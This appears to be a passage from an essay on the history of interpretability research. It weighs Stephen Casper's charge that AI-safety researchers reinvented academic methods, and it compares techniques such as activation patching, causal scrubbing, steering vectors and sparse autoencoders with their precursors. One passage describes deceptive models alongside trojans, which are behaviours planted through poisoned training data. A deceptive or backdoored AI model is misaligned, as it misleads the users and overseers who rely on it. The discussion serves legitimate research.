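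A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne argued that it is better to interest academics in interpretability, because the people able to do this research are often the same people who could improve AI capabilities, and academics will publish something either way. The commenter conceded that success would weaken LessWrong's influence over norms such as when to publish. This was a serious drawback for anyone who relied on those norms to keep dangerous findings private.

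Another call for engagement came in 2023, when the pseudonymous Twitter user @typedfemale wrote that Anthropic should ground its interpretability research in existing topics such as compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero. Anthropic researchers were then studying a related problem, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The user argued that academics who had spent years on such topics were far more valuable to engage than "lesswrong posters".

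### Deliberate separation or mutual ignorance

The documents show that the safety community made deliberate choices, which can be read as separating itself from academic interpretability, but the aim was not to shut out NLP researchers. Soares and Payor wanted to keep findings from people who would use them to build more powerful models. Even the cautious proposal from Hobbhahn and Chan left most work open, and Nanda wrote his guides to bring people into the field.

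The other reading is that the two communities did not know about each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many NLP researchers were unaware of the community growing outside academic channels, and that safety researchers may have taken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest. They base the first claim on knowledge of their own colleagues and offer the second only as a possibility. Both are plausible given where the work appeared.

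Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the guides, whose writers knew that an academic interpretability community existed and wrote about it as a separate one. Nanda linked to reviews of BERTology and probing and to a general survey of interpretability. Elhage and colleagues had pointed to the same BERT literature in 2021. Hobbhahn and Chan mention that Nanda's grokking work had circulated in "the academic interpretability community" after a Twitter thread about it spread widely.

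The people who argued for more contact with academia also had other academics in mind. Conjecture suggested neuroscientists and physicists. The commenter from Melbourne mentioned mathematicians, physicists and colleagues who publish at CVPR and at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, and @typedfemale wanted experts in compressed sensing. None of them singled out the researchers who were already presenting work on the insides of language models at ACL conferences. This looks more like oversight than hostility. The leading figures knew the NLP work and linked to it, but they seem not to have thought of recruiting the people who did it. A newcomer who learned the field from the guides would have seen the links but had little reason to follow them.

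## 2023: a safety researcher's charge of reinvention, and the replies

In 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, accused the safety community, of which he was a member, of neglecting outside research. In the fifth part of the twelve-part Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, he wrote that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. Casper knew the people he was criticising, and he thanked both Olah and Nanda for discussions and comments.

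The charge combines three claims: that an idea already existed, that safety researchers did not cite the people who had it, and that this did some damage. Proving one does not prove the next. Researchers often build on known ideas, and a missing citation may deprive someone of credit without misleading anybody.

### Casper's evidence of insularity

As part of his evidence, Casper said he had often heard safety researchers advise junior people to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but thought this advice produced blind spots. He had also heard colleagues divide the field into mechanistic interpretability and, "somewhat pejoratively", traditional interpretability. These are one person's recollections, without names or dates, though they are consistent with the popular guides that began their language model readings in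 2021 or 2022.

Casper also supported his charge with figures from *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey he co-wrote with Räuker, Ho and colleagues. The survey covers more than 300 works, mostly on the insides of neural networks, in 21 subsections. By his count, only one subsection was about circuits, and only four consisted in significant part of work by the safety community. The survey leaves out saliency maps and similar methods, so the total does not include the research that Olah had wanted to get away from.

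The count is still a rough measure. The single subsection on circuits cites nearly twenty papers and refers to another subsection for circuits in transformers. Three of the 21 subsections describe hazards, such as neurons that a network does not need, rather than methods. Two more cover continual learning (training a network on new tasks without making it forget old ones), and Räuker and colleagues remark that researchers in that area have not concentrated on interpretation. The count shows that the safety community worked on a narrow range of topics, which it may have chosen knowingly, but this is not evidence that anyone repeated old work.

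### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's longest example is about neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like the cat-and-car neuron in *Zoom In*. Safety researchers call these neurons polysemantic and often explain them by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to find out when this happens. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with one direction for each feature:

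w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The network multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's value and adds the results, which gives two numbers. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of those two numbers with the feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose only the first feature is present, with a value of 1. The network stores (1, 0), and the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. With the negatives set to zero, the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which match the original values.

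If only the first two features are present, the network stores (½, √3/2) and reads back ½, ½ and 0, so each of the two appears at half its strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel to zero. The scheme therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. It also makes both neurons polysemantic, since the first number depends on all three features and the second on two of them.

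Elhage and colleagues found that networks adopted such arrangements as features became rarer. They gave a network five features of differing importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

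Casper argued that much of this was less novel than it seemed, because Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described the "entanglement" of representations in 2012. A representation is entangled when the same neurons mix things a person would want to tell apart, such as an object's rotation and its lighting. Researchers who try to disentangle representations want something closer to a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts. Some train particular neurons to match concepts chosen in advance. Others make the neurons in a layer compete, a technique called lateral inhibition. By 2022 this literature was large enough to have its own survey.

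Casper found another precedent in research on language. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), studied word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a model. Under their model of how people produce text, the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per meaning, and commoner meanings get more weight. For "bank" this would be:

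v(bank) ≈ a · v(bank for money) + b · v(bank of a river)

They recovered the separate meanings by sparse coding, which looks for a large set of directions such that each vector is a combination of only a few of them. As far as Casper knew, they were the first in deep learning to call words with several meanings "polysemous" and to describe the embeddings of those words as being in superposition.

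The origin of the vocabulary is hard to establish. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces polysemanticity in machine learning to a different 2016 paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, and adds that neuroscientists usually call it mixed selectivity. Casper listed "distributed coding", from a 1989 article by Simon Thorpe, and "semantic bottlenecking", from 2019, and said he had little desire to search the literature for more.

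The general idea was old, but Casper went too far in equating polysemanticity and superposition with entanglement. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons can store two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with reading the other, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own neuron. No rotation can do that for three features in two dimensions, so a researcher who wants one neuron per feature would have to widen the layer or give up a feature.

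Elhage and colleagues had drawn this distinction in 2022. They suggested that superposition might be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult, because researchers in that field often assume that a few important variables explain the data, whereas a network may need to store many rare ones. This hypothesis about entanglement does more than rename it. The work on word meanings is the closer precedent. Shi and colleagues describe it as an earlier application of sparse coding to internal representations, and credit the later research on toy models with developing related questions, such as when a network benefits from having features share space and what the drawbacks are of computing with features that do.

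Casper's complaint about citations mainly concerned two articles that Olah and colleagues published in 2017 and 2020. In the later one, *Zoom In*, they wrote that separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons was essentially the problem that disentanglement researchers studied, but they cited none of those researchers. They set the literature aside because it tended to focus on known features in generative models. Casper conceded that most disentanglement papers studied autoencoders, which are often generative models, but did not see why that mattered.

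He also conceded that Olah and colleagues seemed to have known the literature, and that their group discussed related work much more thoroughly in 2022. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, Elhage and colleagues write in the introduction that superposition "isn't a novel idea". They cite Thorpe's article and an influential one by Bengio and colleagues, and compare their problem at length with disentanglement and with compressed sensing, the subject that @typedfemale urged on Anthropic in 2023. They claim only that they knew of no earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition of features in a neural network. On superposition, they had largely corrected the omission before Casper complained about it.

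Casper had a better case against another 2022 Anthropic paper, which introduced the softmax linear unit. The unit makes neurons in the same layer compete, so that more of them have a single meaning. This kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, was an old remedy for entanglement, and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, used a form of it. Casper found very little about such work in the paper's discussion of earlier research, and thought this made the technique look newer than it was.

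He offered less evidence that the new terms had done harm. In the post he said only that they may have isolated one generation of researchers from another. In a later comment, scasper wrote without qualification that the work had created "generational confusion and insularity". He said the difference in vocabulary had confused and limited him personally. He added that the disentanglement researchers had produced valuable methods for building models that are easier to interpret, and that the safety community had not. That would be a reason for safety researchers to read the older papers, but it does not show that the new terms had kept them from doing so.

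### Contrast-consistent search

A probe usually learns from examples that a person has labelled. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones without labels. The method uses pairs of contradictory statements, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The researchers train the probe to give the two statements probabilities that add up to about 1, and to avoid the trivial solution of giving both a half. The probe then sorts statements into two groups, which the researchers hope correspond to truth and falsehood.

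Casper thought the approach was promising and called two of his objections nitpicks. He would have named it "contrastive probing", a phrase that Räuker and colleagues use for a method of detecting deception in language models. He also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised", because the method depends on pairs of true and false statements.

A more substantial objection was that Burns and colleagues called their classifier a probe but did not engage with the literature on probing. Others had already trained probes without labels, and Casper gave a 2021 paper by Hoyt and colleagues as an example. Readers can check this complaint against the reference list. The omission also matters somewhat for the science, because NLP researchers had spent years studying how a successful probe can mislead. A reader who knew that work would ask whether this probe had found truth or some other difference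 between the paired statements.

Casper's examples show that probing without labels was already known, but they do not show that Burns and colleagues had reinvented an existing method. He did not say that an earlier paper contained the same training rule. He also did not name anyone the terminology had misled, and wrote only of avoiding possible confusion or isolation in the future.

### Circuits and program synthesis

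Casper divided the study of circuits into two steps. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, then tests the proposal. He was fairly optimistic about testing, for which safety researchers had recently developed a method called causal scrubbing. Proposing the algorithm was much harder, and he thought it closely resembled some established problems in computer science.

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that meets a given specification. In the closely related task of program induction, the specification may be a set of examples. If 2 should produce 4, 3 should produce 9 and 4 should produce 16, the computer should find a program that squares its input. Researchers who guess a network's algorithm from its inputs and outputs do something similar by hand. If they read the algorithm from the weights instead, their work is more like translating from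 one programming language to another. The rule that induction heads follow, for example, would make a very short program.

This comparison made Casper pessimistic. Program synthesis and induction do not scale to large problems. Even translation between common languages such as Python and Java, which people can read, is only partly automatic and relies on many hand-written rules. Network weights are much harder to read, so he expected translating them to be harder still. Circuits researchers had so far avoided this difficulty by choosing tasks simple enough for a person to write the program. Räuker and colleagues had likewise observed that many successes with circuits came from toy models and took intensive effort by experts.

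Casper thought the remedy was to generate candidate programs automatically, and he pointed to people outside the safety community who were already trying. Some extracted decision trees from networks, while others converted networks into programs in small special-purpose languages or into graphs of symbols. He thought some of this work was advancing the safety community's goals faster than the community itself was, but he admitted that it had not yet scaled up or proved very useful for many practical problems.

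This is useful advice, but it hardly supports a charge of reinvention. Casper's complaint was more that safety researchers had not borrowed old methods of program synthesis when they should have. He did not identify one who had presented such a method as new. One commenter thought it possible but far from obvious that interpretability needs program synthesis, and called words like "reinventing" and "renaming" "far too strong" for the comparison.

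Another commenter asked why Casper had not mentioned the reverse engineering of compiled programs, which Olah and Nanda had both written about. Nanda had also consulted an expert on it. Casper replied that Olah and Nanda had drawn analogies but supplied no methods. The commenter thought it was too early to tell whether methods would follow, because both pieces were only a year old.

In one of two looser comparisons, Casper likened network compression to finding a circuit by removing everything that a task does not need. He warned that the remaining parts may be misleading, and cited a 2020 paper by Ramanujan and colleagues, who had made networks with random weights perform a task just by deleting selected weights. When a commenter asked why such a subnetwork should not generalise, Casper accepted that it might, but said his point was that a subnetwork that performs a task on its own need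 not perform it inside the whole network.

Casper also compared deceptive models to trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, typically by tampering with its training data. He called detecting the two almost the same technical problem. He did not consider this a major blind spot, because he thought many safety researchers understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans. A commenter found the comparison a stretch, arguing that a trojan makes a model behave very differently when a certain cue appears, whereas deception depends more on how the model reasons and may not change its behaviour so sharply.

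### What the commenters said

Many readers agreed with Casper. One saw the same neglect of outside work in research on how AI systems could learn human values. Another wrote that knowledge of causality on the Alignment Forum mostly did not go beyond a 2008 textbook by Judea Pearl. A third complained that people on LessWrong coined new terms far too readily. One commenter pointed out a specific omission in the work on causal scrubbing, and a researcher involved in it admitted to a missing citation.

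The most sustained objection came from a commenter who thought it was normal for parallel work to go by different names. The commenter argued that two groups may approach a problem differently, and that separate names can help people keep the approaches apart. The commenter also cited the academic joke that somebody always complains about missing citations, and said that with hindsight a critic can find precedents for almost any paper. Casper answered that the missing citations mattered less than the confusion and redundant work now caused by the line of research that the early articles had started.

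The commenter replied that Casper had not shown this. He agreed that isolation would be bad if it wasted people's effort, but said most of Casper's points were equally consistent with ordinary parallel research. To support the charge, he said, Casper would need to show that someone had claimed a result as new when a particular earlier paper already contained it, or give a real example of confusion that better reading would have prevented. The commenter had also asked whether any older paper on entanglement made the same points as Anthropic's and reported very similar experiments, and Casper did not name one.

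This objection succeeds for superposition, but it is too strict as a general test, because a new name can do harm even if nobody repeats an experiment. Someone who searches for "polysemanticity" will miss papers that only say "entanglement", including any useful methods in them. Casper's closest example of this is the softmax linear unit, though he did not show that Anthropic's researchers would have built anything different if they had engaged with the earlier papers on lateral inhibition.

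In a side argument in the same thread, a similar charge turned out to be narrower than it first seemed once a reader asked for details. The commenter who had mentioned Pearl's textbook also linked an academic survey on causality in connection with finite factored sets, a framework that Scott Garrabrant had proposed on the forums. Another reader took this to mean that academics had already done the same work, could not find the framework in the survey, and asked for a specific page. The first commenter replied that the claim was only that both groups were asking how to reason about causes before anyone has decided what the variables are. Someone else added that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had explicitly built on it.

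One reader strongly downvoted Casper's post for undervaluing reframing, but agreed with him that interpretability researchers had too little incentive to produce good results. The reader argued that people do not see everything that follows from what they already know, so a new description can help them see something they had missed more quickly. Working out a known result for oneself also teaches the process behind it, not just the answer. Casper accepted that reframing could be productive but denied that it reliably was, and he did not think the argument justified redundant work on these particular topics.

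"Toy Models of Superposition" gives some support to the case for reframing. Elhage and colleagues described polysemantic neurons as a result of too many features competing for too little room. This gave them a reason to vary how rare the features were, and they found that networks switch fairly abruptly between dropping a feature and letting it share space. But they also cited the older fields, and while reframing may excuse a new vocabulary, it doesn't excuse leaving out the people who had the idea first.

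## Three disputed techniques compared with their predecessors

A commenter on Casper's post asked for a specific earlier paper that contained what a later one presented as new. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite precedents for three techniques that many people associate with the safety community: activation patching, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Each is an explicit procedure, so a reader can compare it step by step with the older ones and check whom the later papers credited.

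### Causal mediation and interchange interventions

Activation patching descends from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for working out how a treatment has its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, and the method separates the two effects. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. They point out that models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention but cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

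Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In their example, GPT-2 reads "The nurse said that" and gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" a probability of 3.1%. They divide the second number by the first to get a score of about 0.14. When they change "nurse" to "man", the score rises to about 13.1. To find out how much of the rise passes through one neuron, they do the following:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the score.
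2. Run it on "The man said that" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on "The nurse said that" again, set the neuron to the value from step 2, and record the new score.

The change in score between steps 1 and 3 is the neuron's indirect effect. In a small version of GPT-2, changing ten attention heads this way had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six of the ten were in two adjacent middle layers.

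In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used a similar swap for a different purpose, to find out whether BERT follows a particular algorithm when it judges whether one sentence implies another. "Dance" implies "move", but negation reverses the direction, so "not move" implies "not dance". The algorithm first determines how the two words are related, then reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not".

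If BERT works like this, it must store the relation between the words somewhere. Suppose BERT has correctly judged that "not a tree" implies "not an elm". Geiger and colleagues replace the vector at the suspected location with the vector from another example, in which the first word, "pug", is more specific than the second, "dog", instead of more general. BERT should now answer that the implication fails. They called this swap an interchange intervention.

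They considered 36 locations, picked the most promising one and ran about seven million swaps there, one for every pair of examples in their dataset. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted on several groups of examples, the largest of which had 98 members out of 2,678. That is far more than chance would produce, but it is partial evidence, hence the word "partially" in the title. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a later Stanford AI Lab summary of this research, points out that researchers had to decide which locations to test, and a bad choice could miss a real structure.

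Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, gave the method a formal basis and a simpler illustration. In the illustration, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores their sum at a certain location. The researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the contents of that location with what the network stored there for 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Both the 2020 and the 2021 papers cite Vig and colleagues.

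### The ROME paper and the shared arithmetic

In the ROME paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use a method they call causal tracing, which compares three runs of a model on a fact such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and they record every activation. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually no longer gives the correct answer. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one activation to its clean value, then measure how much of the correct answer's probability recovers.

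Meng and colleagues tested it on 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. They had expected strong effects just before the model's answer, but not this early in the sentence.

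A made-up example shows how closely the methods agree. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" in place of "John gave". The score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" as the next word. Suppose the clean run scores 3, the corrupted run scores −1, and the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run scores 2:

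total effect = 3 − (−1) = 4

indirect effect = 2 − (−1) = 3

share restored = 3 / 4 = 75%

Vig and colleagues would describe the same experiment with the corrupted prompt as the original sentence and the clean prompt as the version with a changed word. They would set one component to the value it takes with the changed word and compare the scores, which again gives 2 − (−1) = 3. Their main results divide the difference in scores by the original score. This works for their ratios of probabilities, which are always positive, but would make little sense for a score of −1. They also report a version with plain differences and found that their results still held. Meng and colleagues use plain differences throughout.

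With an interchange intervention, the researcher compares the new answer with the algorithm's prediction. If the algorithm predicts that this swap should make the model choose "Mary", a score of 2 counts as a success because it is positive. In each case the researcher performs the same operation on the model, running it on one input and overwriting an activation with its value from another run. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of what happens inside models when researchers edit their knowledge, describes causal tracing as "essentially causal mediation analysis" of a transformer's internal states.

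The choice of corrupted input does differ, and it affects what a result means. Two prompts that differ in one name isolate the information about that name. Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that such a pair reveals nothing about how the model knows that a name should come next, because both prompts require one. Noise removes much more information about the subject at once and doesn't require a matching sentence, but it may put the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. When Meng and colleagues used much weaker noise, the clean and corrupted runs were too similar for them to measure the effects of individual activations well.

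### Who credited whom

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues credit Vig and colleagues as a source of their method in the introduction, where they describe the method, and in their discussion of related work, which also mentions Finlayson and colleagues' study of verb agreement. Belinkov co-authored all three papers. Meng and colleagues do not cite Geiger's work. They also slightly overstate their advance when they write that causal tracing "introduces paired interventions" for measuring indirect effects, since Vig and colleagues had already measured such effects by comparing pairs of runs.

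The misattribution happened mostly after the paper appeared, when Nanda's 2022 guide credited activation patching to ROME. Nanda later helped to correct this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) cites Vig and colleagues for the technique and lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds "resample ablation". These lists are useful because searching for only one of the names misses much of the literature. But they don't show differences in purpose, such as whether the researcher is looking for important components or testing an algorithm.

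ROME's four researchers worked at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, and they introduced the name "causal tracing" themselves, so this is also not a case of the safety community renaming an academic method. However, an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy supported three of them, and two also received money from a US defence programme on explainable AI. The paper had ties to all three of the groups that work on interpretability.

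ROME's main novelty was its way of editing facts. Meng and colleagues treated one weight matrix in an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key (the subject) into a value (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed a key k for "Space Needle" and a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C summarises the keys the layer normally receives, and using it helps limit damage to other memories. Λ is a vector chosen so that W′k = v exactly. This update rule also has a precedent in earlier work by Bau and others on editing image generators, which the paper cites.

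Meng and colleagues tested the edits on thousands of deliberately false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96% of reworded prompts. It still favored the right answer for 75% of related subjects, compared with 78% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer scored 88% and 40% on the same two measures. The edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, which they took as support for their account of where facts are stored. They also noted that the edits work in only one direction, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to a new city does not add it to the landmarks the model associates with that city.

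### Causal scrubbing

The reinvention charge fits Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* better, because the paper did not cite its precursor. The method tests a complete hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. The paper's example is a network that reads three numbers and should detect whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, component D combines their results, and component C plays no relevant role.

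If that is right, many swaps should not hurt performance. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the researchers can replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other. They can replace C's activation with one from any input. The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, choosing a random permitted replacement at each step, so a single run mixes activations from many inputs. The researchers repeat this many times and measure performance. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses.

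Geiger and colleagues had also tested a proposed algorithm by swapping activations, and some of their swaps should have left the answer unchanged, as in causal scrubbing. But their interchange interventions left the rest of the network as it was, whereas causal scrubbing randomises everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, so it tests more directly whether the hypothesis is complete. However, causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should preserve the behaviour, so it does not check whether the output changes correctly when a variable takes a different value.

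Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. The test checks which inputs a component treats alike, not how to translate an activation into a value. For example, it cannot distinguish "A is active when the first number is greater than 3" from "A is active when it is not", because both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

The post compares causal scrubbing with causal tracing and with ablation, in which researchers remove a component and measure the damage. When a reader on LessWrong pointed to Geiger's papers, a member of the team replied that they had known this work well and thought their method was "importantly different", but had forgotten to cite it. The differences between the methods support that judgment but don't excuse the omission, because readers would have wanted to know how the new test compared with the most similar existing one.

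In later academic work on causal abstraction (2023), Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions. The value that researchers copy into a run may itself come from a run with an intervention, which allows nested swaps like those in causal scrubbing.

### Attribution patching and the return of gradients

Activation patching is slow, because every activation that a researcher wants to test needs its own run of the model. Nanda developed a shortcut with colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, and later wrote it up as attribution patching. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, the rate at which the score m changes as an activation a changes:

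indirect effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient comes from the corrupted run. In the John and Mary example, suppose the activation consists of two numbers, which are (2, 1) in the clean run and (0, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient is (1.2, 0.7). The estimated effect of the patch is then 2 × 1.2 + 0 × 0.7 = 2.4, or 60% of the total effect. The true effect was 3, or 75% of the total.

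Accepting this error lets a researcher get estimates for every activation from two forward passes and one backward pass through the model. Nanda calculated that testing every attention head in GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt would be about 30,000 times faster this way. The estimates are reasonably good for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, but poor for large ones, such as the whole running total that a layer passes to the next. Replacing that much at once is not a small change.

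Attribution patching resembles saliency maps that multiply each pixel's gradient by the difference between the image and a blank or neutral one, but it uses activations inside the model instead of pixels. Vig and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that researchers could in principle compute saliency for internal representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the mechanistic community "has even abandoned the early definitional goal" of distinguishing its work from saliency.

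The mathematics supports them, though Nanda recommended attribution patching mainly for finding candidates to test with real patches or causal scrubbing. A missed component is therefore a more serious problem than a false alarm, since nobody will go on to test it. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, identified two ways the shortcut misses important components. When an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if a large change would matter. A component's positive and negative effects may also nearly cancel in the estimate.

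In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues compared causal tracing with integrated gradients, a saliency method, and found that integrated gradients gave less insight into how the model recalls facts. This was an early reason for caution about gradients, but it did not directly test attribution patching, which uses a single gradient where integrated gradients averages many. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) report in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, published at BlackboxNLP, that a simple method based on attribution patching was nevertheless better at finding circuits than all existing methods.

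### Steering vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made arithmetic with word vectors famous. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Saphra and Wiegreffe trace such methods to older research on word meaning and see their influence in steering vectors, which apply similar arithmetic inside a running language model.

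A common recipe takes n examples of text with some quality, such as friendliness, and n examples without it. The researcher records the model's activations h at one layer for each example and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁺) − (1/n) Σ h(xᵢ⁻)

While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

If the two averages are (3, 1) and (−1, 1), then v = (4, 0). With α = 0.5, an activation of (0, 2) becomes (2, 2). The model's weights stay the same, and the rest of the calculation continues from the altered activation.

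Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2023 called activation addition. They needed only one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", so each average contained a single example. When they added the difference in activations to GPT-2 XL as it processed "I hate you because", the model continued with affectionate text.

The term "steering vector" was already in use. Nishant Subramani and colleagues had published *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* at an ACL conference in 2022. They too added a vector to the hidden states of a frozen model, but they found the vector by optimisation. For a target sentence x, they searched by gradient descent for the vector z that made the sentence most probable:

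z = argmax Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

With the right z, the model reproduced the target sentence almost perfectly. The vector therefore stood for one particular sentence, while Turner and colleagues wanted a vector that would push any text in a certain direction. In another experiment, closer to what Turner and colleagues wanted, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for positive and for negative sentences, and used the difference between the averages to change a sentence's sentiment. Both adding a vector to hidden states and subtracting one group's average from another's were therefore in print in 2022.

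Turner and colleagues got the vector with much less computation, by reading it off the model's activations in a few runs instead of searching for it. They presented this as their advance in the title of their paper, *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, and they cited Subramani. On this evidence, they openly extended a known technique. A newcomer who knew only the later name might still miss the earlier paper, despite the citation.

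Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues placed such methods in a larger programme they called representation engineering. They ran a model on many pairs of contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, took the differences in its activations, and looked for the direction along which those differences varied most. They used this direction both to detect a quality, as a probe does, and to control it, as a steering vector does. They discussed word vectors and compared their results with Turner's, but NLP researchers publicly complained about work the paper had left out. Zou and colleagues presented their "top-down" approach as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, so complaints about their paper apply only loosely to that field.

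Steering avoids one weakness of the older word-vector arithmetic. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics soon found that some interesting patterns in word vectors were unrelated to how models behaved. Researchers apply a steering vector while the model runs, so they can see whether its behaviour changes. A change shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it in some other way.

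### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have the longest ancestry of the three techniques. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked how the brain might represent natural images efficiently. They looked for a dictionary of simple patterns such that a few of them, added together, would approximate any small patch of an image. With x for the patch, D for the dictionary and f for the amount of each pattern, the loss is

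L = ‖x − Df‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many patterns. The second term is the simplest of several penalties that Olshausen and Field tried. Suppose one description of a patch has an error of 0.5 and uses two patterns, in amounts of 2 and 1, while another has an error of 0.1 but uses eight patterns, each in an amount of 1. With λ = 0.1, the first has a loss of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and the second a loss of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, so the method chooses the first.

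Olshausen and Field alternated between finding the best amount of each pattern for each patch, while holding the dictionary fixed, and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the remaining error. The resulting patterns looked like short edges at various angles, similar to those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to.

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search in the first step with a small network, the encoder, which calculates the amounts directly:

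f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the encoder E and the dictionary D together, usually with the same kind of loss. In interpretability research, x is a vector of activations from a language model, and researchers hope that each dictionary item will have one understandable meaning, which would undo superposition. The encoder makes the method much faster on large amounts of data, though the amounts it gives for each dictionary item may be less accurate than those from a full search. The method was not new in 2023 either. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders "are built directly on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning", and their examples include 2011 notes by Andrew Ng.

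Two earlier projects had applied these ideas to language. In 2018 Anant Subramanian and colleagues published SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder to convert word vectors into longer ones whose entries were mostly zero. People found the dimensions of the new vectors much easier to interpret than those of the originals. SPINE used a somewhat different loss and gave each word the same vector in every sentence.

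In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues collected hidden states from all layers of BERT, a transformer, and learned a single dictionary for them by sparse coding, without an encoder. Some dictionary items responded to one meaning of an ambiguous word, and others to patterns across a sentence. Olshausen, who co-wrote the 1996 paper, was one of the researchers.

By 2021, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors and sparse coding to a transformer's activations. In 2023, two groups with links to the safety community applied sparse autoencoders to transformer activations. At Anthropic, Trenton Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion examples of its activations, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 items. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues worked with somewhat larger public models. In a task like the one with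 John and Mary, they also patched dictionary items and could change the model's answer with smaller edits than other ways of dividing up the activations required.

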